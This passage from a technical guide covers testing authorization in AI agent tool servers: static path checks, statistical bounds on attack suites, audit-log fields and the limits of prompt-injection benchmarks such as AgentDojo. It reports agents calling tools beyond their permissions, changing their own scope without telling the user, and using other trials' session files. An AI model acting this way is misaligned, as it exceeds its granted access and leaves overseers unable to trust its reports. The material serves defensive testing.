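The matrix tests only the tools it calls, so the operator also needs to examine the code for tools that bypass the enforcement point. A static check parses the source without running it, lists every tool the server offers, and follows each one's function calls until they reach data or an outside service. The build fails if any path avoids the enforcement point. A simpler check allows only one module to import the database driver. Code that loads modules dynamically or starts another program can escape both checks, so the database account's permissions still matter.

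Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, automated a more general version with a tool called MCPAuthChecker. It finds where a tool call starts running code on an MCP server, follows the paths to sensitive operations such as shell commands, and looks for an authorization check on each path. In a manually verified sample, its authorization detection had a recall of about 92% for Python and 90% for JavaScript and TypeScript, so a clean result from such a tool doesn't prove that a server is safe.

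The code may also contain an authorization check that tests the wrong thing. Many servers authorize one user, store the result, and reuse it on later calls without checking who is calling. Static analysis may pass this code because it finds an authorization check on the path. For unclear cases, MCPAuthChecker runs the server to see whether a call succeeds under the stored authorization.

An operator can test for this with two people. A manager logs in and uses a tool, then a receptionist calls the same tool without a server restart, and then someone calls it without a token. The tester should repeat these calls in the opposite order. The test can also reveal a database connection that keeps the previous user's scope, which a test suite that starts a fresh server for each case would miss.

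MCPAuthChecker flagged weak designs in 2,846 of 6,137 public MCP servers (46.4%). Many may be harmless in practice, because if only the owner can reach a server, no other caller can be mistaken for the owner. In a separate preliminary look at 87 popular MCP-related projects, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

### How to read zero failures

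Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and n independent attempts all fail. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 48 attempts, the exact bound is 6.05%, and the shortcut gives 6.25%. The interval formula used earlier gives 7.4% because it is two-sided. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

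ScopeGate's suite had 48 attacks and no bypasses, but this result doesn't support even the 6% figure. The formula assumes a random sample of the attacks the system will face, but Mellafe Zuvic wrote these by hand and describes the result as bounded by the attacks in the suite. Repeating the attacks would add no evidence, because the program gives the same answer each time. The suite was still useful because it exposed the flaw with NaN amounts.

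Related test cases also provide less evidence than independent ones. Two of the reviewers that Jing and colleagues tested made no errors on 160 cases, which suggests an upper bound of 1.9% on the error rate. But those cases came from 40 scenarios with four versions each. If the four versions always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be 40 and the bound 7.5%. The bound also doesn't carry over to different kinds of requests. One of the two reviewers, GPT-OSS Safeguard, then judged 1,215 requests written in formal policy languages and got only 84.2% right.

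Some failure rates can be determined from code, without sampling. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) measured how often three models called tools outside their permissions on 200 adversarial tasks. When only the prompt stated the limits, the rate ranged from 4% to 37%. The paper's alternative is a proxy that hides forbidden tools and blocks calls to them, and its failure rate of zero follows from the proxy's code. Blocking is necessary because a model can try to call a tool it was never shown.

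For a tool with no hotel parameter, the tester only has to check once per release that the schema lacks the field and that the server rejects a call that includes it.

A result of zero leaks can mean that the model resisted the injection or that the interface made the leak impossible, and confusing the two leads to wrong conclusions. Baig and colleagues recorded no leaks in 108 injection trials in which the interface lacked the parameter or the prompt forbade its use. They warn against counting those trials as evidence that the models resist injection, because no model could have followed the injected instruction where the parameter was missing.

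Tests should therefore count proposed and executed calls separately. In the experiments of *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), some models often requested actions with an invalid proof of authority, but none of those requests ran when a gate checked every call. In the same experiments, labels describing a message's origin changed how readily models acted, and the effect differed between models. Such a label can alter an agent's behaviour even when no authorization code reads it, so the operator should rerun the end-to-end tests with the real model after adding one.

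### What the audit log has to record

An agent's own account is poor evidence of what it did. None of the 12 agents that changed their scope in the ablation told the user. Test verdicts should come from the server's records, which need more detail than many logs contain:

```
{ "decision": "allow", "reason": "all_checks_passed",
  "principal": "manager-17", "actor": "booking-assistant",
  "peer": "certificate 8c41", "credential_id": "tok-5520",
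  "scope_issued": ["harbour"], "scope_in_force": ["harbour"],
  "tables": ["reservations", "customer"],
  "filter": "hotel = harbour", "policy_version": 212 }
```

The two scope fields show whether a session's scope changed after the runtime issued it. The record includes the tables and the filter because Baig and colleagues found gaps in their own logs. When developers wrote joins as free text, the log named only the main table, so it would not have shown a leak through the guest table. Their log still omits the filter, so when a manager has several hotels, it can't show whether a query was for the right one.

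The `principal` field shows whose credential the caller presented, but someone else may have been using it. When agents in the ablation used other trials' session files, one Claude trial wrongly appeared to have obeyed an injected instruction. The researchers found the misattributed records by their timestamps because each trial lasted only a few minutes. A manager's session may last all day, so an operator needs other evidence, such as the connecting program's certificate in the `peer` field.

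Dantuluri and Sundi require a tamper-evident log in which every privileged action can be attributed to a delegation chain. That chain also comes from the presented tokens, so a stolen token can produce a consistent record that attributes the action to the wrong person. To test this, the operator can use the manager's test token from a receptionist's computer and ask an investigator to work out what happened from the log alone.

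### What the public benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the results in earlier sections, tests a different boundary, with the attacker's text placed in emails, files and other data that the agent's tools return. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make its 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900. Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and inboxes to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were completed, because a model acting as judge could be misled by the same injection.

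The AgentDojo benchmark reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. An agent that is safe only because it does nothing scores poorly on the first two measures. In the 2024 tests, less capable models often looked safer, partly because they couldn't carry out the attacker's task. AgentDojo therefore also runs the attacker's tasks as ordinary requests to see whether the agent can complete them.

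An agent in AgentDojo receives the user's instructions, a list of tools and the state of the simulated world. It receives no token, header, session or role, and its one user is always genuine, so a runtime that accepted a forged `role` field could get a perfect security score. The original attacks also did not include forged metadata inside tool results, which Choi and colleagues had to add.

The benchmark by Jing and colleagues is closer to the problem because it varies the evidence of permission. But the reviewer receives that evidence as given, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a runtime collected it from a trustworthy source. Until a public benchmark includes credentials and caller metadata, operators have to test this part of the system themselves, mostly with methods that web developers already use.

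### Acceptance checklist

1. Every case in the matrix gives the expected result at every entry point.
2. Each refused credential has an accepted counterpart that differs in one respect.
3. Removing a check from a test copy makes the suite fail.
4. No tool schema contains a field that selects the tenant, and the server refuses such a field if a client sends it.
5. In the release about to ship, no tool reaches data or an outside service except through the enforcement point.
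6. A second user on a running server gets none of the first user's permissions.
7. Every request on the fixed list of lawful requests still succeeds.
8. The log shows the principal, the connecting program, the scope in force and the reason for each decision.
9. Attack results state who chose the attacks, how many there were, and how many calls the model proposed and the runtime executed.
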